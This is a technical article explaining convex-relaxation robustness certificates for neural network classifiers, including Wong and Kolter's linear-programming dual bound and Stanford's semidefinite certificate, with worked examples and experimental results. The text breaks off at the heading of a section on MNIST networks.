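# Convex-relaxation robustness certificates from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and DeepMind

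## What a robustness certificate is and how a relaxation produces one

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind to an input can alter a neural network's answer. The standard setting is image classification, where the network uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each possible class and answers with the highest-scoring class. By 2014 researchers had found that changes too small for a person to see can give a wrong class the highest score. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. A certificate proves that a given picture has no adversarial examples within a given set of allowed changes, so no attack limited to those changes can succeed.

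From late 2017, machine-learning groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and DeepMind found ways to produce certificates efficiently. They all used a convex relaxation, an easier optimization problem that allows every output the network can produce, plus some it cannot. If none of the allowed outputs is wrong, the network cannot produce a wrong one. Allowing the extra outputs makes the computation fast, but it also means the proof sometimes fails for a network that is robust.

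### The verification problem

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function, very often the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), defines the general verification problem as showing that whenever the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. The two sets together are called the specification.

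For robustness, X is usually an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of all inputs in which every coordinate differs from the original by at most ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel may independently get lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that this convention makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible but does not fully describe which pictures look alike to people.

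The set Y contains the outputs in which the true class scores above every rival. Write s(x′) for the score of the true class at a perturbed input x′ and r(x′) for the score of one rival. The problem for that rival is then

minimize s(x′) − r(x′) over all x′ in the ball.

The quantity s − r is the margin. If its minimum over the ball is positive, r stays below s for every input in the ball. With ten classes, there are nine rivals, so a certificate consists of nine positive minima, one for each rival. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) uses this form. Other papers maximize r − s instead, so their certificates consist of negative maxima.

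A certificate covers one input and its neighborhood, and it doesn't guarantee that the network's answer is correct. A network can provably give the same wrong label throughout the neighborhood of an image. The usual summary statistic, the certified error, therefore counts every test example for which there is no proof that the network is both correct and robust.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

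A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and it is linear within each of these two phases. Fixing the phase of every ReLU leaves a linear program, the optimization of a linear function under linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. Ehlers (2017) built a solver on this fact in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

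No method can avoid this blow-up on every network unless a very widely held belief in computer science is false, because the exact problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it quickly in all cases would also solve quickly every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. An example from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, makes the reason visible. Take a graph, a set of points with edges between some of them, and ask how to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run from one group to the other. This is the maximum-cut problem, a classic NP-hard one. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each point and two ReLUs for each edge:

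ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The output is the sum over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, the output is convex in each input, so moving that input to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. Doing this for each input in turn brings them all to 0 or 1, where the output equals the number of edges whose ends lie in different groups. The largest output over the box is therefore the size of the maximum cut. The box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around its center.

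Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave the original hardness proof in *Reluplex* by encoding logical formulas as networks, but the proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that one component, meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, accepted every number between 0 and 1. They replaced it with a component whose output is zero exactly when its input is 0 or 1. Their repaired proof also gives a stronger result, that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

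Later work has shown that several seemingly easier cases are still hard. Making the network narrow does not help much. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one input and layers only four units wide, though it is easy at width one. Hard cases also do not depend on precisely aligned weights. Soltanalian adds independent random noise to every weight and shows that, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on all the resulting networks. These worst-case results rule out an exact method that is fast on every network, but exact solvers can still be fast on some networks, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

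### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". A program that returns "unknown" for everything is sound, so the usefulness of an incomplete verifier depends on how often it proves something. The relaxation methods from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and DeepMind are sound and incomplete. Wong and Kolter explain that using such a test to screen incoming images will flag some harmless inputs but miss no adversarial example within the chosen radius.

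An attack, by contrast, can disprove robustness but cannot prove it. The PGD (projected gradient descent) attack starts at a point in the ball, repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the network's loss, and moves the point back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. Any misclassified point it finds is a counterexample to robustness, but if it finds none, a longer search or a different starting point might still have found one.

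The margin at any point an attack visits is an upper bound on the true minimum margin, and a relaxation gives a lower bound. Over a test set, the share of examples that an attack makes the network misclassify is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the share that a relaxation fails to certify is an upper bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, report both bounds for a network trained on handwritten digits. On 1,000 test images with ε = 0.1, the PGD attack produced an error of 9% and their relaxation left 18% uncertified, so the network's true worst-case error on those images is between 9% and 18%. One cannot tell from these two figures alone whether the gap comes from a weak attack or a loose bound.

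Soundness proofs also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but actual hardware rounds. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with rounding downward, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 evaluates to 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited such differences to build networks with a hidden switch that reacts to the order or precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested gave bounds that the deployed network violated. A certificate is therefore a theorem about the idealized network, though the result doesn't show how often ordinary certificates are wrong, because these networks were built to deceive.

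### Three answers for one small network

Raghunathan and colleagues compare relaxations on a network small enough to work through by hand. Set its radius to 1 and add a constant so that the output becomes a margin. The original input is (0, 0), so x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = 2.5 − z₁ − z₂.

The smallest margin occurs where z₁ + z₂ is largest.

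Finding the exact maximum takes four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units. If both units are active, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is active, it is x₁ − x₂. Both are at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. The maximum is 2, reached for instance at (1, 0), where both units equal 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the network is robust.

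**Interval arithmetic** computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it does the reverse. It then applies the ReLU to both limits. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so z₁ and z₂ both lie in [0, 2]. Their sum is then at most 4 and the margin at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is negative and so does not prove robustness. The real network cannot reach 4, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for this conflict because it treats each unit separately.

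**The triangle relaxation** keeps more of the structure. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive, so that the unit is unstable: both phases are possible. The graph of z = max(0, x) over this range is a bent line, and the smallest convex set around it is the triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

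Ehlers used these constraints inside an exact solver and computed ℓ and u with interval arithmetic. The area of the triangle is −ℓu/2, so looser bounds on the unit's input make the triangle larger and include more values that the network cannot reach. If ℓ and u have the same sign, the unit is linear between them and needs no relaxation.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns verification into a linear program. Zhao shows by induction over layers that this is sound. Each triangle contains the true graph of its ReLU, so the relaxed set contains every combination of values the network can produce, and the minimum over this larger set cannot be higher than the network's true minimum.

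In the example both units have ℓ = −2 and u = 2, and the upper edges of the triangles are

z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2.

Adding these inequalities cancels the x₂ terms and leaves z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The linear program reaches 3, for example at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, where the real units would both be 1. The guaranteed margin is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This is better than the interval result because x₂ must now have the same value in both units, but the relaxation still fails to prove something true.

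Adding the two inequalities was already an instance of **weak duality**. To get an upper bound on a maximum under constraints of the form g ≥ 0, one can multiply each g by a nonnegative number and add the results to the objective. At every permitted point the added terms are nonnegative, so the maximum of the new objective is at least the old maximum, whichever nonnegative multipliers are used. The multipliers are the dual variables, and finding the best ones is the dual problem. With multipliers 1 and 1 on the two upper edges, z₁ and z₂ cancel out of the objective, leaving x₁ + 2, and the bound is 3. With 2 and 2, the new objective is −z₁ − z₂ + 2x₁ + 4, whose maximum is 6 because neither unit can be negative. This bound is much looser but still valid. For the margin, the directions reverse, and each choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. This is useful in practice because one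 can stop the search for good multipliers early, or take them from a formula without searching, and still have a proof.

The example network is robust with a margin of 0.5, but neither interval arithmetic nor the triangle relaxation can prove it. One remedy is to tighten the bound. A semidefinite program can constrain z₁ and z₂ jointly, which brings the bound below 2.5. Another is to search case by case, as Reluplex and branch-and-bound verifiers do. This takes at most four cases here, but could take 2³⁰⁰ in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs that Katz and colleagues studied. A third is to keep the loose bound and change the network. If training had produced a constant of 3.5 instead of 2.5, the triangle relaxation would have certified the result, and at 4.5 interval arithmetic would have been enough. The groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and DeepMind built fast bounds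 that can fail to prove a true property, and trained networks to suit those bounds, while others were building exact solvers.

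## Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound and provable training

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University posted the first version of their paper on 2 November 2017. It gives a fast formula for a lower bound on the worst-case margin and a method for training a network until the formula yields a robustness guarantee. The formula simplifies the triangle relaxation and often gives a weaker bound than solving the relaxation exactly, but the bound is differentiable, so a network can be trained to improve it.

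### The adversarial polytope and the linear program

Each perturbed image x′ within distance ε of an image x produces a vector of class scores. Wong and Kolter call the set of all these vectors the adversarial polytope. The set is usually not convex, so its worst point is hard to find. The triangle relaxation encloses it in a larger convex set, the convex outer bound, and minimizing the margin over this bound takes one linear program per rival class.

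Locus Lab (2019), Kolter's research group, tested the linear program on a toy problem in a tutorial. Twelve random points in the plane were each randomly assigned to one of two classes, and a network with 100 hidden units classified all twelve correctly. The linear program certified eight of the points. For three of the other four, the network's decision boundary runs through the square of allowed perturbations, so those points are not robust and cannot be certified. The last point is visibly safe in a plot, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. According to the tutorial, the relaxation is "far too loose to be useful" on ordinary networks trained on real data.

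Solving the linear program is also slow. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about five minutes per image on a four-core processor, for networks with at most 500 hidden units. At that rate, a single pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, would take about seven months, and training requires many passes.

### The dual as a backward pass

By weak duality, any feasible choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the linear program doesn't have to be solved. Wong and Kolter derive their formula from the program's Lagrangian dual. The same formula can be derived by rewriting the margin layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and replacing the term for each ReLU with a lower bound.

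For a network with one hidden layer, let a = W₁x′ + b₁ be the inputs of the hidden units, z = max(0, a) their outputs and W₂z + b₂ the class scores. The W's are matrices of weights and the b's are vectors of constants. Let c have a 1 for the true class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere, so that the margin is c·(W₂z + b₂). Now set ν₃ = −c and ν̂₂ = W₂ᵀν₃, where the subscripts of ν count layers and the input is layer 1. The margin becomes

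−ν₃·b₂ − ν̂₂·z.

Each hidden unit contributes −ν̂z to this, where ν̂ is the unit's entry in ν̂₂. The next step is to bound that contribution from below by an expression in a, the unit's input. There are four cases:

- If the unit is active throughout the ball, z = a. The contribution is −νa with ν = ν̂.
- If it is inactive throughout, z = 0 and ν = 0.
- If it is unstable and ν̂ is positive, a large z lowers the margin. The upper edge of the triangle, z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), limits how large z can get. It gives −ν̂z ≥ −νa + ℓν, with ν = uν̂/(u − ℓ).
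- If it is unstable and ν̂ is negative, a small z lowers the margin. The lower edges are z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, and mixing them gives z ≥ αa for any α between 0 and 1. So −ν̂z ≥ −νa, with ν = αν̂.

Collecting the ν's in a vector ν₂ leaves −ν₂·a, which equals −ν₂·b₁ − ν̂₁·x′ with ν̂₁ = W₁ᵀν₂. The attacker can move each coordinate of x′ by ε in whichever direction hurts, so the smallest value of −ν̂₁·x′ over the ball is −ν̂₁·x − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, where ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The complete bound is

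J = −ν₃·b₂ − ν₂·b₁ − ν̂₁·x − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0),

where the sum runs over the unstable units. In a deeper network the same steps repeat, and every further hidden layer adds its own constants and its own sum over unstable units.

The first three terms of J give the margin of the unperturbed image in a simplified network, where each ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed factor: 1 if active, 0 if inactive, and u/(u − ℓ) or α if unstable. The term with ε is the largest amount by which a perturbation can reduce this network's margin. The last term is never positive, because ℓ is negative for an unstable unit. It accounts for the upper edge of the triangle passing above the origin, which allows the relaxed unit to have a positive output when its input is zero.

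To compute the ν's, one starts with −c at the output, multiplies by the transposed weights, scales each unit's entry, and repeats the last two steps back to the input. This is almost the same as backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradients used in training. Both scale by 1 at an active unit and by 0 at an inactive one, so they differ only at unstable units. Wong and Kolter therefore describe the dual as a network itself, and ordinary deep-learning software can evaluate it.

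### Fixing α

The α's are the only free variables left. The best values recover the optimum of the linear program, and all others give a bound that is no higher but still valid. Wong and Kolter don't search for the best ones (a DeepMind group soon built a dual in which the search runs separately for each input). They set

α = u/(u − ℓ)

at every unstable unit. The scaling factor is then the same for positive and negative ν̂, so the whole backward pass becomes linear. Geometrically, the line that bounds the ReLU from below is now parallel to the one that bounds it from above.

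The small network from the previous section, with margin 2.5 − z₁ − z₂, shows the computation in full. Treat the margin as the single output, so that c = 1, W₂ = (−1, −1) and b₂ = 2.5. The rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden layer has no constants, x = (0, 0) and ε = 1. Both hidden units have ℓ = −2 and u = 2, which makes the factor 2/4. Then

ν₃ = −1
ν̂₂ = (1, 1)
ν₂ = (0.5, 0.5)
ν̂₁ = (0.5 + 0.5, 0.5 − 0.5) = (1, 0)

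and

J = 2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5.

The 1 is ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, and the 2 comes from the two unstable units, which contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1 each. The result matches the optimum of the linear program but requires no solver. The match is exact because both entries of ν̂₂ are positive, so α does not affect the result.

### Limits for the hidden units

The formula requires lower and upper bounds, ℓ and u, on the input to every hidden unit. Interval arithmetic gives them exactly for the first hidden layer. Finding the lower bound for a deeper unit is the same kind of problem as finding the lower bound on the margin. Cutting the network off at that unit, putting a single 1 in c and evaluating J gives ℓ, and using −1 instead gives −u. The bounds must be computed layer by layer because each layer's bounds depend on those before it, and looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

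The fixed α can make the dual formula's lower limit looser than the one from interval arithmetic. Suppose that another unit in the example network takes z₁ + z₂ as its input. The true range of this sum is 0 to 2. The dual formula gives an upper limit of 3, which is tighter than the 4 from interval arithmetic. For the lower limit, the entries of ν̂₂ are now negative, so α affects the result, and the formula gives −1. Interval arithmetic gives the correct limit of 0, as would the dual formula with α = 0. With the dual limits alone, the new unit counts as unstable although its input is never negative. It would still be sound to take the tighter limit from each method, which gives a range of 0 to 3.

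### Training on the bound

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which one can write in terms of the margins over the rivals:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−margin)).

The loss falls whenever a margin rises, and J is at most the margin at every point of the ball. Replacing each rival's margin with its J therefore gives a number at least as large as the loss on any perturbed version of the image. Wong and Kolter call this number the robust loss, and their Theorem 2 proves the inequality for losses that, like cross-entropy, depend only on differences between scores. In code, the negated J's replace the network's scores. In the example, J = −0.5 gives a robust loss of 0.97, while the true worst-case margin of 0.5 gives 0.47. Having several rivals adds further slack, because the bound allows a different perturbation for each rival, while a real attacker must choose a single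 perturbation.

Training for robustness in principle means choosing weights that minimize the loss at the perturbation that maximizes it. The usual approach, adversarial training, approximates the maximization with a PGD attack. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that it therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimizes an upper bound. The worst-case loss can't exceed the upper bound, so a low upper bound guarantees a low worst-case loss.

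Duality also removes the inner search. A better choice of α raises J and so lowers the robust loss, which is the goal of training the weights too. The whole problem is therefore a minimization, and fixing α leaves only the weights to optimize. The robust loss, ℓ and u are then explicit formulas made of matrix products, absolute values and maxima. The loss has a gradient almost everywhere, so stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples, can minimize it as it would an ordinary loss. When Locus Lab retrained the toy network this way, the bound certified all twelve points.

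### Screening inputs at test time

The robust loss covers only the training images. A researcher can compute a new certificate for each labeled test image, but someone using the network on new images has no labels, and an attacker may already have altered those images. For these images, Wong and Kolter test whether the predicted class is certified in the ball around each image as received.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image x into x̃ by moving each pixel at most ε. Then x lies in the ε-ball around x̃. If the certificate holds throughout that ball, the network gives x and x̃ the same label. So if the attack changes the label, x̃ cannot be certified, and the test flags it. False alarms come from harmless images that lie close to a decision boundary or for which the bound is too loose.

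### Experiments

Wong and Kolter trained networks on four datasets, once normally and once with the robust loss. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain small grayscale images of digits and clothing, HAR contains smartphone motion-sensor data labeled by the wearer's activity, and SVHN contains street photos of house numbers. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units, for 4,804 ReLUs in all. They measured each network's error on clean test data, its error under a PGD attack and its certified error.

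| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | normal | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | normal | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | normal | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
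| SVHN | 0.01 | normal | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the text of the paper gives a certified error of 42.09% instead of the 40.67% in its table.)

On MNIST, no attack within the radius can raise the error above 5.82%, whereas the normally trained network has no certified images. Every clean MNIST image that the screening test flags is among the 5.82% counted in the certified error. That 5.82% includes the 1.80% of images that the network misclassifies, which the test may or may not flag, so the test's false-alarm rate on clean images is between about 4% and 5.8%.

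Results on the other datasets are less favorable. Robust training more than doubled the clean error on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, it left two in five images uncertified at a radius of only about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The bounds are tightest on HAR, where the true worst-case error is between 21.52% and 21.90%.

Tjeng and colleagues built an exact solver and ran it on the whole test set for the MNIST network, finding either a counterexample or a proof for every image. The true worst-case error was 4.38%. The PGD result and the certified error differ by 1.71 points, of which 0.27 came from attacks that PGD missed and 1.44 from robust images that the bound could not certify. Some of the 1.44 points may arise because the exact solver considered only valid pixel values, while the formula for J also lets the attacker make a black pixel darker than black.

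The bound is looser at larger radii. For networks of the same design trained at ε = 0.3, Tjeng and colleagues found a true worst-case error of 25.79%, compared with the dual bound's 35.03%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 48.98% and 62.49%. MNIST at ε = 0.3 has since become a poor test for comparing methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports nearly the same trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy for three newer training methods based on interval arithmetic, probably because they have reached a limit on that benchmark.

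### Why training tightens the bound

The triangle relaxation loses precision only at unstable units. If every unit keeps its phase throughout the ball, the network is linear there, the last term of J disappears, and J exactly equals the smallest margin. Because robust training favors a high J, it favors weights that keep units from switching phase around the training images or that reduce the effect of switching units on the margin.

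In the example network, the relaxation bounds z₁ + z₂ by 3, while the true maximum is 2. Adding a constant of 1 to the input of both hidden units changes their limits to −1 and 3. The true maximum rises to 4 and the bound to 4.5, which halves the gap. With a constant of 2, the limits are 0 and 4, so neither unit can switch off, and the bound and the true maximum are both 6. Training can raise the output constant to make up for the larger sum.

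Trained networks show the same pattern. Tjeng and colleagues found an average of about 121 unstable units per image in the MNIST network trained on the dual bound, and about 546 in a network with the same architecture trained against PGD attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues, who had exchanged networks with Wong and Kolter, report that a typical input makes 20% of the hidden units switch in a network trained on the linear-programming bound and 75% in one trained for a different Stanford certificate. The linear program failed to certify 22% of test images on the first network, 97% on the second, and all of them on a PGD-trained network.

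In the MNIST experiment, training on the dual bound mainly made the network's robustness easier to prove. Two networks with identical architecture did equally well against the PGD attack, with errors of 4.10% for the PGD-trained network and 4.11% for the dual-bound one. The PGD-trained network was better on clean images, with an error of 0.96% against 1.89% by Tjeng and colleagues' count. But with up to 20 minutes per image, the exact solver could only place the PGD-trained network's worst-case error between 4.21% and 7.21%, so that network may be just as robust as the other or considerably less so. Keeping units in one phase probably also explains some of the dual-bound network's lost clean accuracy, since a network that is nearly linear around every training image has less freedom to fit the data.

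### What the method costs

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, which Wong and Kolter put at two to three orders of magnitude more than normal training. Evaluating J takes little computation once ℓ and u are known. Most of the computation goes into finding these limits for all the hidden units.

Two terms of J make the limits on hidden units slow to compute. The norm ‖ν̂₁‖₁ adds up absolute values, so it requires each entry of ν̂₁ separately for every hidden unit whose limits are wanted. The sum over unstable units likewise requires each ν separately. Because the fixed α makes everything linear, Wong and Kolter can share much of this work between units. They push one vector forward through the network for each input dimension and one for each unstable unit, then use the results for all later layers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network with about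 120 unstable units needs about 900 passes, compared with one in normal training.

The bound needs the most passes at the start of robust training, when the network is least suited to it. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) describes a convolutional MNIST network trained normally for 100 epochs (full runs through the training data) and then for 100 more with Wong and Kolter's method. Memory requirements made certificates at ε = 0.1 impossible to compute until epoch 32 of the robust phase, and those at ε = 0.2 and 0.3 impossible throughout. Larger color images and wider layers increase both counts. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that such methods worked only for relatively small networks, and used random projections to estimate the computationally demanding sums.

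## Stanford's first semidefinite certificate and the regularizer built from it

Wong and Kolter's method must recompute bounds on the hidden units for every image. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, avoid this by computing, for each pair of classes, one upper bound on how fast the margin between the two can change anywhere in the input space. If the predicted class's margin over every other class exceeds ε times the bound for that pair, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction. The bound comes from a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimizes a linear function over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The method works only for networks with one hidden layer.

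### From the gradient to a quadratic program

Let f be the margin of the true class over one rival, and let ∇f be its gradient, which lists the slope of f in each input coordinate. If f were linear, an attacker who can move every coordinate by ε could lower f by up to ε‖∇f‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. For a neural network, this formula is only an approximation, with the gradient taken at the input x. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), an early single-step attack, relies on this approximation.

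The approximation can fail badly. In the small network from earlier sections, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both units are off at the point (−0.1, 0), so the gradient is zero. Moving x₁ to 0.9 switches both on and lowers the margin by 1.8. Several early defenses made the gradient small at the training images, but the margin still bent sharply nearby, and stronger attacks exploited this.

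Raghunathan and colleagues get a true bound by integrating. The change in f from x to x′ is the integral of the slope along the straight line between them:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + τ(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dτ.

Every point of that line lies in the ball, and no coordinate of x′ − x exceeds ε, so

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε · max ‖∇f(x̃)‖₁ over all x̃ in the ball.

The kinks of the ReLU do no harm, because the argument needs a gradient only almost everywhere.

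The maximum on the right is still hard to compute. With one hidden layer, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where W contains the first layer's weights, v is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and s contains the derivatives of the activation functions. For a ReLU, the derivative is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Finding which on-off patterns occur inside the ball is the same combinatorial problem as before. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid it by letting every entry of s vary freely between 0 and 1, whether or not any input produces that combination. This can only raise the maximum. It also removes x from the problem, which then depends only on the weights.

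One more identity gets rid of the absolute values: ‖g‖₁ is the largest value of t · g when each entry of t may range over [−1, 1]. The result is a quadratic program,

maximize tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s over s in [0, 1]ᵐ and t in [−1, 1]ᵈ,

for m hidden units and d input coordinates.

In the small network, the gradient of z₁ + z₂ is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). Its ℓ1 norm is twice the larger of s₁ and s₂, so the quadratic program gives 2. At the origin with ε = 1, the margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is the exact answer. The derivation also covers sigmoid units, whose derivative never exceeds 1/4, so the bound on the change is four times smaller.

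### The semidefinite relaxation

The quadratic program closely resembles the maximum-cut problem, and Wang, Prakriya and Jha later proved in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) that the program is also NP-hard. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson relaxed maximum cut by replacing each ±1 variable with a unit vector and each product of two variables with the inner product of their vectors. Raghunathan and colleagues relax their quadratic program in the same way.

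First they substitute s = (1 + q)/2, so that every variable ranges over [−1, 1]. They then stack the constant 1, t and q into one vector y with D = 1 + d + m entries. The objective becomes ¼yᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. Equivalently, it is ¼⟨M, yyᵀ⟩, where the angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up. The matrix yyᵀ has rank one, no negative eigenvalues, and diagonal entries of at most 1. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem:

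maximize ¼⟨M, P⟩ over all P with no negative eigenvalues and diagonal entries of at most 1.

Any such P is a table of the inner products of D vectors of length at most 1, which is where the vectors in Goemans and Williamson's picture come from. (The M printed in the paper pairs the constant 1 with q, but the derivation requires pairing it with t.)

For the small network the objective is

t₁ + ½[q₁(t₁ + t₂) + q₂(t₁ − t₂)].

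If the variables are ordinary numbers, the best choice sets each to 1 or −1. Then t₁ and t₂ are either equal or opposite, so one of the two inner brackets is zero and the other is ±2. The total is at most 1 + 1 = 2. Vectors t₁ and t₂ can also be perpendicular. Their sum and difference then both have length √2, and q₁ and q₂ can point along them, which makes the second term ½ · 2√2 = √2. The first term, the inner product of t₁ with the vector standing for the constant 1, can still reach 1, so the SDP gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

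The guaranteed margin is 2.5 − 2.41 = 0.09. It is positive, so this relaxation proves the network robust, where interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation both failed. Two simpler bounds that Raghunathan and colleagues use as baselines, which multiply the sizes of the two layers' weights, also fail because they exceed 2.5. Using the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, gives a bound of 2.83 on the change. Using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives a bound of 4.

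Raghunathan and colleagues had presented the relaxation as a heuristic for a hard problem. Wang and colleagues used Alexander Grothendieck's 1956 inequality to show that the SDP's value is never more than 1.783 times that of the quadratic program. Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are to approximate, it is NP-hard to approximate a closely related matrix problem to within a factor smaller than Grothendieck's constant. In practice the loss can be much smaller. For a network with 16 hidden units trained on MNIST, Wang and colleagues tried every on-off pattern and found that the quadratic program's exact value was 175.2, compared with 185.2 for the SDP.

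### Training the dual variables with the weights

Adding the SDP's value to the training loss would push the network toward small gradients, but solving an SDP at every training step is far too slow. Duality removes the obstacle, as it did for Wong and Kolter. Take any list c of D numbers. For every permitted P,

⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ cⱼPⱼⱼ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cⱼ, 0),

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or 0 if all are negative. The first term is at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal entries, and that sum is at most D. In the second term each Pⱼⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side therefore bounds the SDP from above for every c, and the best c attains the SDP's value exactly.

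In the small network, D is 5. Setting c to zero gives a largest eigenvalue of √6 and a bound of 5√6/4 ≈ 3.06, which is valid but too weak to prove anything. With c = (2, 2 + √2, √2, √2, √2), whose entries correspond in order to 1, t₁, t₂, q₁ and q₂, the largest eigenvalue is 0 and the bound is (4 + 4√2)/4 = 1 + √2.

The training objective is the usual classification loss on unperturbed images plus, for every pair of classes, a multiple of the right-hand side above. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights and the c's together. For MNIST, the c's form 45 lists of 1,285 numbers, one list per pair of classes. Training them as parameters is practical because the same lists apply to every image. In Wong and Kolter's method, the best α's differ from image to image, which is one reason to set them by a formula instead.

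The slow part of a training step is finding the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, which the gradient depends on. The Lanczos algorithm, a standard iterative method, finds it quickly. To save more time, Raghunathan and colleagues pick one class at random at each step and update only the nine pairs that contain it. They also found that some pairs of classes determine the certificate far more often than others. Penalizing those pairs more heavily, and revising the penalties every 20 epochs, improved both the certificate and the error under attack.

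The current c's provide a certificate at any moment in training, and the final ones were almost as good as those from solving the SDPs fully. A network trained another way needs one SDP per pair of classes, which takes about ten minutes each, or about eight hours in all. After that, certifying an image requires only its class scores. The bound on the change is proportional to ε, so the largest radius the method can certify for an image is the smallest ratio of its margins to the corresponding bounds per unit of ε.

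### Five networks on MNIST

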